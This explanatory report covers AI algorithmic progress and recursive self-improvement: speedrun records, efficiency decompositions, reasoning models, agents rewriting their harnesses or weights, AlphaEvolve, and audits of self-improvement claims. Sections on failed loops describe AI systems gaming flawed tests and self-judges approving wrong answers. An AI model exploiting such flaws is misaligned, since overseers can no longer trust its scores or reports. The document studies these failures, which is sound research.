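In October 2024 the Muon optimizer cut the time by 21% in one step, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Proportionally, that equaled about five average records. A month later, an entrant cut another 8% by adding direct connections between early and late layers, a pattern that computer-vision researchers had used since 2015. Most records were smaller improvements, and AI systems contributed to a few of the recent ones.

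The pace also varied. The time fell about sixfold in the first six months, from 45 minutes to 7.2, but the next fivefold reduction took more than a year.

Everyone in the competition optimises one small model for one target, so the results can't show whether the improvements would help with other models or targets. Muon was adopted for much larger models, but the optimizer dispute showed that the size of its advantage there is uncertain.

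Gundlach and colleagues studied how concentrated the gains were over a much longer period. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms reduced the computing needed to train a model to a given result by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. To find out where this gain came from, Gundlach's team added and removed well-known improvements in small models and measured how much computing each version needed to reach the same loss.

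Most improvements gave less than a twofold gain. Multiplying the separate results gave a predicted gain of 21.7 times over an LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and was the leading design before the Transformer. When the team combined the improvements in one model, the actual gain was 7.9 times. Including published estimates for techniques the team had not tested brought the total to about 76 times, far below 22,000.

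Much of the gap closed when they compared models of different sizes. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the amount of computing. At a fairly high loss, the LSTM needed about eight times as much computing as the Transformer, and at a lower loss it needed 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to the computing budgets of 2023 and arrived at this breakdown:

| Change | Estimated gain in efficiency | Share of total |
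|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| From the 2020 scaling rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Combined | about 3,360 times | 100% |

The shares are on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. Just two changes account for 88% of the total.

This is a long extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiments had 29 million weights. It also depends heavily on how well the LSTM scales, and a better-tuned LSTM might have narrowed the gap. The two changes still made up most of the total when Gundlach and colleagues varied their estimate of the scaling difference by 25% in either direction. They ran no experiments on training data, which may explain part of the remaining 6.5-fold difference between their total and the earlier total.

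The concentration may also reflect what developers were looking for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that they found algorithms suited to large scale because they were scaling up. If computing budgets had stayed flat, they might have put more effort into improvements that help small models, and the gains over the same ten years could have been spread more evenly across improvements.

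### The jump with reasoning models

The period that Gundlach and colleagues studied ended just before reasoning models arrived. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a pretraining loss of about 0.902, almost the same as GPT-4o's 0.904. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model assigned to each correct token, as Raschka explains, so these figures correspond to typical probabilities of 40.6% and 40.5%. Yet o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's index, 22 points above GPT-4o. It also scored 12 points above GPT-4.5, which was clearly better than o3 at predicting text.

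*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models changed similarly, but by less. In figures reproduced by oaoage, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same pretraining loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

Reasoning models also write much longer answers, so some of the gain might come from the extra computing this takes. DeepSeek's results suggest that extra computing alone isn't enough. Taking GPT-4o's most common answer from 64 attempts at each problem in the 2024 mathematics contest raised its score only from 9.3% to 13.4%, while R1 scored 79.8%. R1 had learned to check its work and change course within a single answer, whereas separate attempts can't build on one another.

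DeepSeek also reports that the gains from its new training method were uneven across tasks. R1 and an earlier model, V3, share the same pretrained base but differ in their later training. R1 doubled V3's score of 39.2% on the mathematics contest. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it improved only from 88.5% to 90.8%, and on a test of following instructions it fell from 86.1% to 83.3%.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the overall trend broke when reasoning models arrived. It used four measures: Epoch's own capabilities index, the ECI; the "time horizon" from the evaluation organisation METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time; an index built from mathematics benchmarks; and an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

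Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the scores, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a particular date. A flexible curve can fit past data well and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI also tested each curve's forecasts. It fitted the curve only to results up to a given date, checked its predictions for the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test.

On three of the four measures, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well, so the test is stronger evidence that progress sped up than that it sped up in a single jump. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dated the change in the ECI to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-mini, and the change in METR's time horizon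 to October 2024.

Progress on WeirdML V2 did not accelerate, and a single straight line predicted the results best. Models in this test get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. Epoch AI also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real change. The three measures that did accelerate focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Progress in work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

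### How uneven steps make a smooth curve

A total can rise steadily even when a few large discoveries supply most of it. Suppose a company makes ten useful discoveries in an average year, arriving at random. Nine in ten are worth 1 point and the other is worth 20, so the large ones supply 69% of all progress. The typical variation in a year's progress, as a fraction of the average, is

√(mean of s²) / (mean of s × √n)

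where s is the size of a discovery and n is the average number per year. Here the mean of s is 2.9 and the mean of s² is 40.9. With ten discoveries a year, the company's annual progress varies by about 70%, so a nearly empty year can follow a spectacular one. If ten such companies share their discoveries, n rises to 100 and the variation falls to 22%.

The example assumes that discoveries are independent, but a method like reinforcement learning for reasoning spreads from one company to the next. If every company adopted it at once, the combined curve would bend sharply. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that companies sped up at different times. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's didn't speed up until late 2025, for reasons that are in dispute. Charts of the best available model followed OpenAI while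 it was ahead and Anthropic after it caught up, so the overall pace doubled only once, even though each company's pace had doubled.

When computing grows steadily, the benefit of a single discovery can also spread over many years and look like smooth algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues note that the computing used for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, and that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with it. The efficiency of modern Transformers relative to the LSTM therefore rises by about 63% a year, even without any new inventions. The same models have a constant twofold advantage when compared with an ordinary Transformer.

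Charts of AI progress are also prone to survivorship bias, the distortion that comes from looking only at successes. Analysts often plot only the models that beat every earlier one. GPT-4.5 scored below o1 on Anthropic's index, so a best-so-far chart of that index would leave it out, along with the months of computing behind it. The chart would stay flat until the next record, and a trend line drawn through the records would hide even that. To check for this bias, Epoch AI repeated its test with all the main numbered releases from three companies, whether or not they set a record, and reached the same broad conclusions. But that check can't include models that companies never released.

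The speedrun's 77 records also don't show how many attempts failed to set one. Published training costs leave out failed attempts too. DeepSeek puts the cost of R1 at $294,000, which covers the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero and R1 and the creation of some training data. The table has no entry for the trials on the smaller model, the process reward models or the tree search, so developing R1 cost more than $294,000, by an amount that DeepSeek did not report.

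## Can an AI system today change itself and get better?

AI systems today can change themselves and get better, within limits. AI agents have rewritten their own code and memory, and in one recent experiment a model edited its own weights. Some of these systems then did better on tasks that weren't used in making the changes. They improve by trial and error, as human developers do, and many of the changes they try make them worse.

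In nearly all these systems, an AI agent proposes changes, and the system tests them and keeps the ones that score well. Later proposals build on the changes that stay. The systems differ mainly in what they change, which can be the harness, the weights or the software that trains the next model. People still choose the tasks and, almost always, how to score them.

A rising score inside the loop is weak evidence of improvement, because a loop that keeps the highest-scoring results also keeps some that scored well by luck. A held-out test is better evidence, since the loop never used its tasks to choose a change. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, checked 90 studies whose authors describe their systems as recursively self-improving. Only 60% reported such a test, and only 22% tested the results of two or more reruns of the whole loop. In a random sample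 that a person coded independently, the shares were 45% and 14%.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) changes its own harness, the code around its language model. It started as a simple coding agent with a language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and editing files. The model's weights never changed, but the rest of the agent was ordinary Python code, so the agent could attempt to improve it just as it would attempt any other coding task.

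The system keeps an archive of working agents. In each round, it picks one as a parent, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring so far. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at the benchmark, proposes one new feature and adds it to its code. The resulting agent first attempts ten tasks. If it doesn't run or can no longer edit code, the system discards it. Otherwise it joins the archive and attempts another 50 tasks. On the main benchmark, the most promising agents attempt 140 more, which makes their scores more reliable.

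That benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks in existing Python projects. Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds, which took about two weeks. Of the 80 new agents, 39 had lost the basic ability to edit code. The starting agent solved 20% of the tasks, and the best new agent solved 50%. It could view a file a few lines at a time and replace exact pieces of text, while the starting agent had to handle whole files. It also made several attempts at a problem and used a model to choose the best one, which presumably makes each answer more expensive.

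Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment on Polyglot, whose tasks cover several programming languages. The score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the whole benchmark. The gain was about a third smaller on the whole benchmark, as one would expect when a search selects the highest-scoring version using noisy scores.

The archive let the system recover from bad steps. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their own parents, and a search that only built on its best agent would have abandoned them. Zhang and colleagues compared several versions of the system:

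| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30% |
| Frozen improver | 39% | 28% |
| No archive, always builds on the latest agent | 23% | 14% |

In the version with a frozen improver, the starting agent made every change, even after other agents had become better. This version still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 when the improver wasn't frozen. A fixed agent that kept trying was therefore enough for most of the improvement. Telling whether the rest came from a better improver would take a more direct test.

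The gains carried over to new conditions, but unevenly. On SWE-bench, Zhang and colleagues put a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, into both harnesses, and the evolved one scored 59.5% against 19% for the original. The best SWE-bench agent also doubled the starting score on Polyglot, to 28.9%, although it had not been run on that benchmark before. The best Polyglot agent raised the SWE-bench score only from 20% to 24.5%. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Polyglot itself, it scored 36.8%, only slightly above the original's 35.6%. People set the benchmarks, the archive and the rule for choosing parents, and the agents could not edit them.

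### Eight days of unattended rewriting

Weco AI, a company that builds research agents, has applied the loop to agents that do a kind of AI research. Such an agent takes a program and repeatedly edits it to improve a measurable result, such as a model's accuracy. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes Weco's system AIDE², in which one research agent rewrites the code of another.

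The agent under revision trains machine-learning models, writes algorithms for programming-contest puzzles, and improves the harnesses of other agents. Each task has a fixed dollar budget, so a new version can't win by spending more. The agent can see a public score while it works, but whether the new version replaces the old one depends on a private score on hidden data. This makes it harder to win just by fitting solutions to the public score.

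In eight days, AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven, the last at step 85. The agent's average private score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which took two years of human work, scored 0.749. Two other complete runs kept two and four rewrites, so the number of improvements varies a lot from run to run.

The starting agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution, which can leave a search stuck. The final agent divided its effort among five strategies, such as cautious edits or aggressive rewrites, and every five steps it reworked the best solution under a different strategy. It also read a short summary of its earlier attempts, while the starting agent reread the full history each time. The summary made a typical prompt about 7 to 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark, and left more of the budget for new attempts.

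Some of the changes the loop kept weren't useful. One new rule was meant to stop the agent from choosing solutions that had scored well by luck, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed it on later runs, they found it had never changed a choice. Another change fixed a scoring script that had crashed on all of a task's test cases whenever any one failed. This fix may have raised the agent's grade without improving its solutions, though it can't explain gains on other benchmarks.

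Srikanth and colleagues tested for such gains on four benchmarks that had not influenced the run. The final agent matched or beat the human-built one on all four. On one, the agents had to improve the core of a weather-forecasting model, a subject absent from the tasks used for selection. The final agent found a good solution in all three attempts, while the starting agent and the human-built agent each found a comparable one at most once. However, the version from step 47 did better than the final agent on two of the four benchmarks (on weather the two were almost level), so a higher grade did not always mean a better agent on other tasks.

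Weco's production agent did all the rewriting, using a more capable model than the agent it revised. Srikanth and colleagues call the process recursive because each round edits the latest accepted version. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, though, only the revised agent (X) improved, while the improver (I) stayed fixed. A later trial tested whether a discovered agent does the rewriting better, but the result was inconclusive.

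### Instructions and memory

Some systems edit only the text that the model reads, leaving the model and the harness code unchanged. In *Recursa* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the same model solves tasks, diagnoses its failures and revises its own instructions, skills and memory. After each edit, it retries the affected tasks and some it had already passed, and it keeps the edit only if the failures go away and no new ones appear. On held-out legal tasks, the share that passed every check rose from 30% to 55% with one model and from 35% to 46% with another.

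In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a separate, unchanging agent to update other agents' memory. Task success rose in 35 of 37 combinations of model and benchmark. Even Claude Opus 5, one of the strongest models, improved from 72.4% to 87.9% on a test of tool use in retail conversations. The baseline was the same model without the new memory system, so the gain includes the effect of people's design work as well as the automatic updates.

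In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, Yang and Xu (2026) let an agent controlling a simulated robot arm rewrite a short list of rules and facts in its prompt. A new version replaced the old one only if it passed at least three more validation trials and was no less safe. Over five runs, the resulting agents passed 18 to 42 more of 99 held-out trials than the original. Most of the improvement came from needing fewer calls to the language model, which were limited to 14 per trial. The agents learned little about the robot's body, and the benefit did not carry over when Yang and Xu tried a different model. Like the gain from shorter prompts in AIDE², this gain is real under a fixed budget but may shrink if the budget grows.

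A system can also improve without a score to guide each step. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes SelfSearch, in which agents modify themselves using records of earlier modifications and get no reward from the tasks during the search. Their average success still rose in all six settings the developers tested. However, the agents learned from past trials rather than identifying better designs without them.

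### Training on filtered answers

Developers usually change a model's weights by training it, and the model can write its own training examples if there is a way to filter out the bad ones. In STaR, the model writes solutions to a set of problems, and a program discards every solution with a wrong final answer. Developers train the model on the rest, and each newly trained version attempts the problems again. People supply the problems, the answers and the training method.

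The model can learn from its own writing because the filter adds information. If it solves a certain kind of problem one time in ten, it has about an 81% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, and training on the successes makes them more common. If it succeeds only once in a thousand tries, that chance is less than 2%, so there are almost no successes to train on.

A filter that checks only the final answer also accepts solutions with bad reasoning. If a model reasons correctly on 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses on the other 60%, a quarter of the guesses will be right. So 55% of its solutions pass the filter, and 15 of every 55 that pass are guesses.

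Reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the method behind DeepSeek's R1-Zero, works on a similar principle. Results are less dependable when a model judges its own outputs. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite a study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more outputs while the model's accuracy on a hidden test stayed the same.

### A model that edits its own weights

In these methods, the model supplies examples and a training algorithm changes the weights. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, instead blocked every kind of training and gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, access to its own 27 billion weights. The model could change the weights with Python code. It could also run itself up to 20 times to inspect its internal state or to compare its edited and original versions on practice problems.

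Fan and colleagues called this "self-rewriting". They set the goal of fixing whatever failure an initial test revealed without lowering accuracy. The main failure was that many answers reached the length limit before the model had finished reasoning. The researchers also told the model how to fix it, for instance by studying its failed answers first.

The largest gains came from a series of eight sessions. When the model proposed an edit, Fan and colleagues tested it on practice problems that the model could not use in the session, and the model then decided whether to submit the edit. In three sessions the model found no edit worth keeping, and in two more it withdrew its edit after the test. Fan and colleagues then tested the three submitted edits on 490 new mathematics problems, with eight answers to each problem. One edit made no clear difference, and the other two raised accuracy from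 57.2% to 61.3% and 63.8%.

The best edit was simple. It added 0.5 to one setting, the time-step bias, in all 48 layers that use a particular form of attention. By the model's own account, those layers then forget earlier text sooner, so long reasoning gets stuck less often. The held-out results fit that account:

| Version | Correct | Ran out of tokens | Correct among finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|
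| Original model | 57.2% | 33.6% | 86% |
| Edit from session 2 | 61.3% | 28.8% | 86% |
| Edit from session 8 | 63.8% | 26.1% | 86% |

The last column follows from the other two because an answer that runs out of tokens counts as wrong. The edited models finished more of their answers, and the finished ones were right about as often as before. This helps anyone working under the same 16,384-token limit. But only 5.6% of the original model's answers ended in a loop, so a higher limit might have let it finish many of its other incomplete answers without any edit.

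The sessions did not build on one another, either. Each began with the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the one before it. Fan and colleagues write that accuracy only rose over the eight sessions, but this depended on the order of the sessions. If the best session had come first, the next submitted edit would have lowered accuracy. The test before submission would not have prevented this, because the best of the three edits and the one that turned out to make no clear difference both gained 2.5 points on it.

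In another experiment, Fan and colleagues overwrote part of one layer with noise in a copy of the model. The copy then solved none of the test problems. They asked the undamaged model to repair the copy and told it only that some values were corrupt. It found the damaged part and capped the extreme values there. That change alone would have restored accuracy to 55%, close to the original 58.5%. But the model also applied the same cap to 19 healthy parts of the network, and the repaired copy reached only 33%.

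Smaller models from the same family failed at both jobs. The 2-billion-weight model wrote code that crashed nine times in ten, described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights" and made no edit. After editing itself, the 4-billion-weight model solved none of the problems in its own tests, but it kept adding edits and withdrew them only at the end. The 9-billion-weight model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

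The largest model did better mainly because it dropped edits that tested badly. But the comparison rests on one complete self-editing session for each smaller model, under conditions in which the 27-billion-parameter model didn't improve itself either. That model succeeded only after Fan and colleagues shortened the answers in its practice tests, which gave it time to run more tests.

### AlphaEvolve and the machinery of training

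An AI system can also help its successor by improving the software and chips used to train it. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that runs on Gemini models, has done this at Google. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a person writes the instructions and supplies a starting program and an evaluator to score new versions. Gemini models then propose changes to programs from a database. The system compiles and scores each result, adds correct, high-scoring programs to the database and discards the rest. Google DeepMind (2025) recommended the method for problems where a program can clearly measure progress.

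One of AlphaEvolve's targets was a kernel, a small program that carries out a heavy calculation on a chip. This one multiplied matrices and was used to train Gemini. Chips multiply large matrices in blocks, and the speed depends on how the program divides them up. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that AlphaEvolve found a faster way to divide them by measuring how long each version took to run, without any description of the hardware.

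According to Google Cloud, the kernel became 23% faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. Running 1.23 times as fast cuts the kernel's own running time by about 19%, so a 1% saving overall implies that the kernel had taken up only about 5% of training time. Under the scaling law with an exponent of 0.05, spending the saved time on more training would lower the loss by only about 0.05%, which would make Gemini's successor hardly more capable.

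AlphaEvolve also improved the rule that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The new rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing power worldwide. Google measured this in everyday use, so the gain held outside the search that produced it. The improvements to the kernel and the scheduling rule did not change AlphaEvolve's own code or the way it searches.

Google has since extended the work to hardware and other infrastructure. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve helped design the next generation of TPUs, Google's AI chips, and cut by 20% the extra data that the database Spanner writes for each request. Digital Today's *Google DeepMind releases one year results for AlphaEvolve* adds that AlphaEvolve took two days to improve the rules for what to keep in a cache, a job that can take people months.

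Companies outside Google can use it too. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a private preview for cloud customers in December 2025, and it became generally available in July 2026. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. This speedup is far larger than the 1% saved on Gemini, perhaps because Google's engineers had already tuned their code thoroughly.

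## Has any system become better at improving itself?

In a few experiments, a later version of a system's improver produced larger gains than an earlier version did from the same starting point. The advantage was modest or held only under some conditions, and nobody has shown that it keeps growing with each generation.

Most self-improving systems have never been tested this way. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison with a frozen improver doesn't qualify, because the two runs soon had different agents to improve.

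### Five claims about a self-improving system

Chen, Zhu and Zheng distinguish five claims that a study can make, each of which needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Better product | The final system beats the original | A test of both on tasks that played no part in the search, with an independent grader |
| Accumulation | Performance rises over successive rounds | The same kind of test at each round |
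| Repeatability | The process works again when rerun | At least two complete reruns, each with a tested result |
| Better improver | A later improver produces better successors than an earlier one | Both improvers at work on the same starting system with the same budget |
| Compounding | The gains in the improver themselves grow | Repeated comparisons of improvers, with the total cost |

A system with a fixed improver can satisfy the first three claims, and many useful systems do no more than that. Only the last two claims concern recursion, and an intelligence explosion would require improvements that compound.

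Chen, Zhu and Zheng searched for preprints posted by 17 October 2026 that use "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant, to see which claims have support. They found 114 studies that had built and tested a loop, 90 of which describe their own system as recursively self-improving. Only 22% of the 90 tested two or more reruns. Of the 45 that claim gains accumulate, 27 tested the system at successive rounds or checkpoints.

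The gap between claims and evidence is widest for the claim that a system has become better at making improvements. Of the 26 studies that claim this, 23 report a related comparison, and 22 of those comparisons favour the new method. But only four studies tested an earlier and a later version of the improver on identical starting systems with matched budgets. Three more used identical starting systems but did not state that the budgets matched, and seven compared a changing improver with a fixed one over a whole run.

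These counts cover only what papers report, and some teams may have run tests they didn't publish. An AI assistant did the first round of classification and made many mistakes. A person independently classified a sample, and a third reader settled 177 disagreements between the AI and the person, siding with the person in 174. But for the comparisons of improvers, Chen, Zhu and Zheng relied on a separate human coder.

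### The swap test

Suppose a system scores 40 on a hidden test, and its improver raises the score to 46 in the first round. Several rounds later the system has reached 60, the improver has rewritten itself, and the next round adds only 2 points. The improver seems to have got worse. But a system at 60 may be harder to improve than one at 40. A swap test separates the two explanations by giving both improvers the same system and the same budget:

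| | Gain on the original system (score 40) | Gain on the later system (score 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Original improver | +6 | +1 |
| Later improver | +9 | +2 |

The run itself shows only the +6 and the +2. All four numbers together show that the later improver is better on both systems, even though progress slowed. Rising gains can also be misleading. If gains rise from 6 to 9 points during a run, but the original improver would also have gained 9 points on the later system, the system has become easier to improve and the improver is no better.

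Chen, Zhu and Zheng prove a general version of this point. If a system's state always determines which improver it has, ordinary runs can't show that the improver makes a difference, however many there are. A fair comparison of improvers has to start from identical systems. Equal scores aren't enough, because one system may have many easy gains left and the other none.

Demonstrating compounding would take more than one swap test. In the example, the later improver beats the original by 3 points on the original system. A third improver would have to beat the later one by more than 3 points on the same system, and the margin would have to keep growing with each further generation.

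### What the four matched comparisons found

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) is the oldest of the four. Its improver is a program that uses a language model to rewrite other programs. In each round, the improver rewrites its own code so that it can make larger improvements to programs for other tasks. The rewritten improver did better than the original with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral, which suggests that the loop depends on a fairly capable model.

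*MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer gain. Its system can create training data, edit its harness or train its weights, and a scheduler decides what to do next. A single open model with 35 billion weights does every job, including revising the scheduler's policy after each round. Tan and colleagues made two copies of the system that the first round produced, then ran the original improver on one and the revised improver on the other. The average score on four coding, science and mathematics benchmarks rose by 4.9 points with the original improver and by 7.2 with the revised one.

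They then continued both branches to a fifth round. With revisions to the improver, the gain fell from 10.9 points in the first round to 7.2 in the second and 1.4 in the fifth. Without revisions, it fell to 0.7 in the fifth. The advantage of revising the improver shrank from 2.3 points a round to 0.7. The later rounds give no sign that gains compound, but they can't show whether the improver itself had stopped getting better, because after the second round the branches were working on different systems and the better one had less room left to improve.

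Tan and colleagues expected the decline. They describe a closed loop as an amplifier that makes the most of abilities the model already has. They think going beyond those abilities requires outside information, such as documents, measurements, expert advice or a verifier's results.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the improver writes workflows, which are plans for dividing a research task among several copies of a model. The researchers trained the model on its own best work, then had the untrained version carry out workflows written by both versions. The trained version's workflows won 64% of the comparisons. Two other language models judged the results, and one of them had also generated the tasks. Eight of the 12 tasks had supplied the training data, so part of the advantage may come from familiarity with those tasks.

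*Sivia* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides the fourth comparison. Its system draws overview figures for scientific papers, and it revises both its drawing instructions and the updater that proposes changes to them. Given the same starting instructions as the original updater, the learned updater proposed a change that gained 9.90 points. The comparison used one set of starting instructions and one learning history, and members of the research group chose which updates to accept.

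The inconclusive trial of AIDE² was a similar comparison. Srikanth and colleagues had the human-built agent and an agent the loop discovered each improve the same starting agent, with three runs each. The two groups finished at 0.780 and 0.782. The discovered agent was better at the tasks, but the three runs did not show that it was better at improving another agent.

### When the score rises and the system doesn't improve

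A loop keeps whatever its test rewards, including behaviour that exploits a mistake in the test. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe a project by Jiaming Wang in which an agent spent 123 rounds developing skills for a robot. The test for reaching a target used a sphere as its boundary, and the agent learned to stop exactly on the surface. Accepted changes passed repeat trials, trials in new scenes and a held-out task, yet the robot never succeeded at the target task. New scenes can't expose an error like this if success is judged by the same flawed rule. People also had to repair the harness about twice for every change the loop accepted.

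Even a sound test sometimes makes a useless change look like an improvement by luck. Reusing the same test examples makes this worse, because each new proposal builds on what earlier scores revealed. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on a program that predicts forest types. A small language model proposed up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds, and the loop chose among them using the same 2,000 or 10,000 examples every round. The researchers then checked every accepted change on 50,000 other examples. Under the worst selection rule they tried, 20.7% of the accepted changes brought no improvement.

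Their own rule, REUSE, accepted no such changes in 60 runs. It reveals to the proposer only which change was accepted, if any, and it sets a threshold strict enough to cover every series of decisions that could have led to that point. In round 10, with eight candidates per round and two earlier acceptances, there are 2,304 possible series. Keeping the chance of any error in the whole run to 5% limits each comparison in that round to an error chance of about two in a billion.

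Accepting useless changes did less damage here than one might expect. With 2,000 test examples, a simple loop that always kept the best-looking change accepted 75 useless ones over 30 runs, but its final programs still improved by 7.04 percentage points, compared with 7.02 for REUSE. The useless changes mostly wasted steps and inflated the reported gain by 0.43 points. A drawback of REUSE is that its threshold gets stricter in long runs, so an improvement has to be larger to count. Detecting an improvement half as large takes about four times as many test examples.

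A model that judges its own work can drift from the truth even without a fixed flaw like the robot's sphere. Training rewards whatever the judge accepts, so the model learns to write convincing answers. In an experiment by Chenyu Zhou, which Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite, a model's judge approved 72% of its answers at first and 94% later, while the share that matched the hidden correct answers stayed at 20%. Other models used as judges accepted many of the same errors, as did a strict panel of three.

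Self-judging doesn't always get worse. After two rounds of training, the model Lee and colleagues used agreed with outside judges 93% of the time, up from 73%. But the outside judges were also language models, so the model may have become a better judge or may have come to share their preferences.

Training a model on its own outputs can also narrow the range of what it does. Suppose a model solves 1% of problems by an unusual but valid method. In a random sample of 100 of its solutions, there is a 37% chance that none use this method, and a model trained only on such a sample may stop using it. Over many generations of training, such losses can lead to model collapse.

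Two systems that revise their own training data show related declines. ECG-RSI produces data for training models to read electrocardiograms. Over three rounds, its error rate on the examples that guided the loop fell from 39.6% to 21.3%. But the gains on seven outside benchmarks shrank from 13.1 points to 3.0 and then 0.4, and scores on three of the seven fell in the last round. DataFoundry, which prepares training data, did best after two rounds, and a third round lowered its finance score from 66.1 to 58.3. Chen, Zhu and Zheng report both cases but don't isolate the cause, so narrowing is only one possible explanation.

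Good filtering can prevent much of the damage. Lee and colleagues had the model compare its own attempts in a tournament and trained it only on the winners. After two rounds, it scored higher on four research benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, where programs check the work, its score fell from 37.3% to 35.2%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### When checking costs more than proposing

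A model can write a new instruction or tool in one short session. Testing whether it helps requires running the agent again on a set of tasks, often once for each candidate and again for older versions. *The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) measured the resources this process takes for agents working through a series of tasks. The researchers let the agents learn from each task only after recording its score.

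In three methods that test their changes, checking took 75%, 78% and 94% of the tokens used for improvement. One of them, EvoSkill, used 455 million tokens on extra attempts and proposals, less than 5 million on writing the skills themselves, and far more than either on checks.

Zhang, Li and Wang compared these methods with a much simpler one. After every four tasks, the agent revised a short note about its recent failures, and it read the note before each later task. It never tested whether a revision helped. These are the results for one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench:

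| Method | Tasks solved | Tokens spent on tasks | Tokens spent on improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 69.7% | 186 million | 0 |
| EvoSkill | 71.9% | 182 million | 716 million |
| RRSI | 74.2% | 187 million | 418 million |
| Meta-Harness | 77.5% | 184 million | 578 million |
| Short note | 78.7% | 214 million | 0.3 million |

The note solved only one more task than Meta-Harness, so its lead in accuracy means little. The difference in token use is much larger. Across two models and two sets of tasks, the note was at least as accurate as all three methods and used 66% to 71% fewer tokens on average.

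Methods that use many tokens to improve would compare better over a longer series of tasks. Meta-Harness used about 0.34 million fewer tokens per task than the note did. If that saving lasted and the updates stopped, Meta-Harness would make up for its extra improvement tokens after about 1,700 tasks. A company that runs an agent millions of times could easily justify that. Tokens are also an imperfect measure of cost, since about 98% of Meta-Harness's improvement tokens were input to the model, and developers usually charge less for input than for output.

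The note is still a useful baseline for claims about recursion. If an agent can get the same benefit from a page of reminders, researchers need evidence that an elaborate loop produces something more, such as a better improver.

### How far outside checks can help

Much of this trouble comes from weak tests. In mathematics and programming, developers can often use proof checkers and hidden tests instead, which don't change when the model's own standards do.

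Exact checking also shortens the search. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) describes a search procedure that repairs small logic programs with eight inputs and seven gates. Each gate can be AND, OR or XOR, so there are 2,187 possible programs. A verifier tests each proposed program on every possible input, so it never accepts a wrong one. Trying programs one by one took 1,094 checks on average. When the verifier returned an input on which a program failed, the search could skip every other program that failed on the same input, and the average fell to about 10 checks.

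The better search found solutions sooner, but both methods could solve exactly the same problems. The range of solvable problems changed only when the rules let the search edit more gates. It could produce 81 different programs by editing the four lowest gates, and 2,187 by editing all seven. Similarly, a self-improving agent can score higher under a fixed budget because it searches better, without being able to solve anything that a longer search would have missed.

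Repeating a check has limits too. Lu shows that a majority vote among independent checks makes random errors rarer. But language models that share a bias aren't independent, so asking more of them can produce a larger majority for the same mistake.

Even when each answer can be checked exactly, deciding whether one version of a system is better than another is a statistical question. A proof checker can confirm that a new version solved 60 of 100 test problems and the old one solved 50, but that doesn't prove the new version will do better on next month's problems. Testing that requires a fresh sample of problems, and testing a claim about the improver still requires a swap test.

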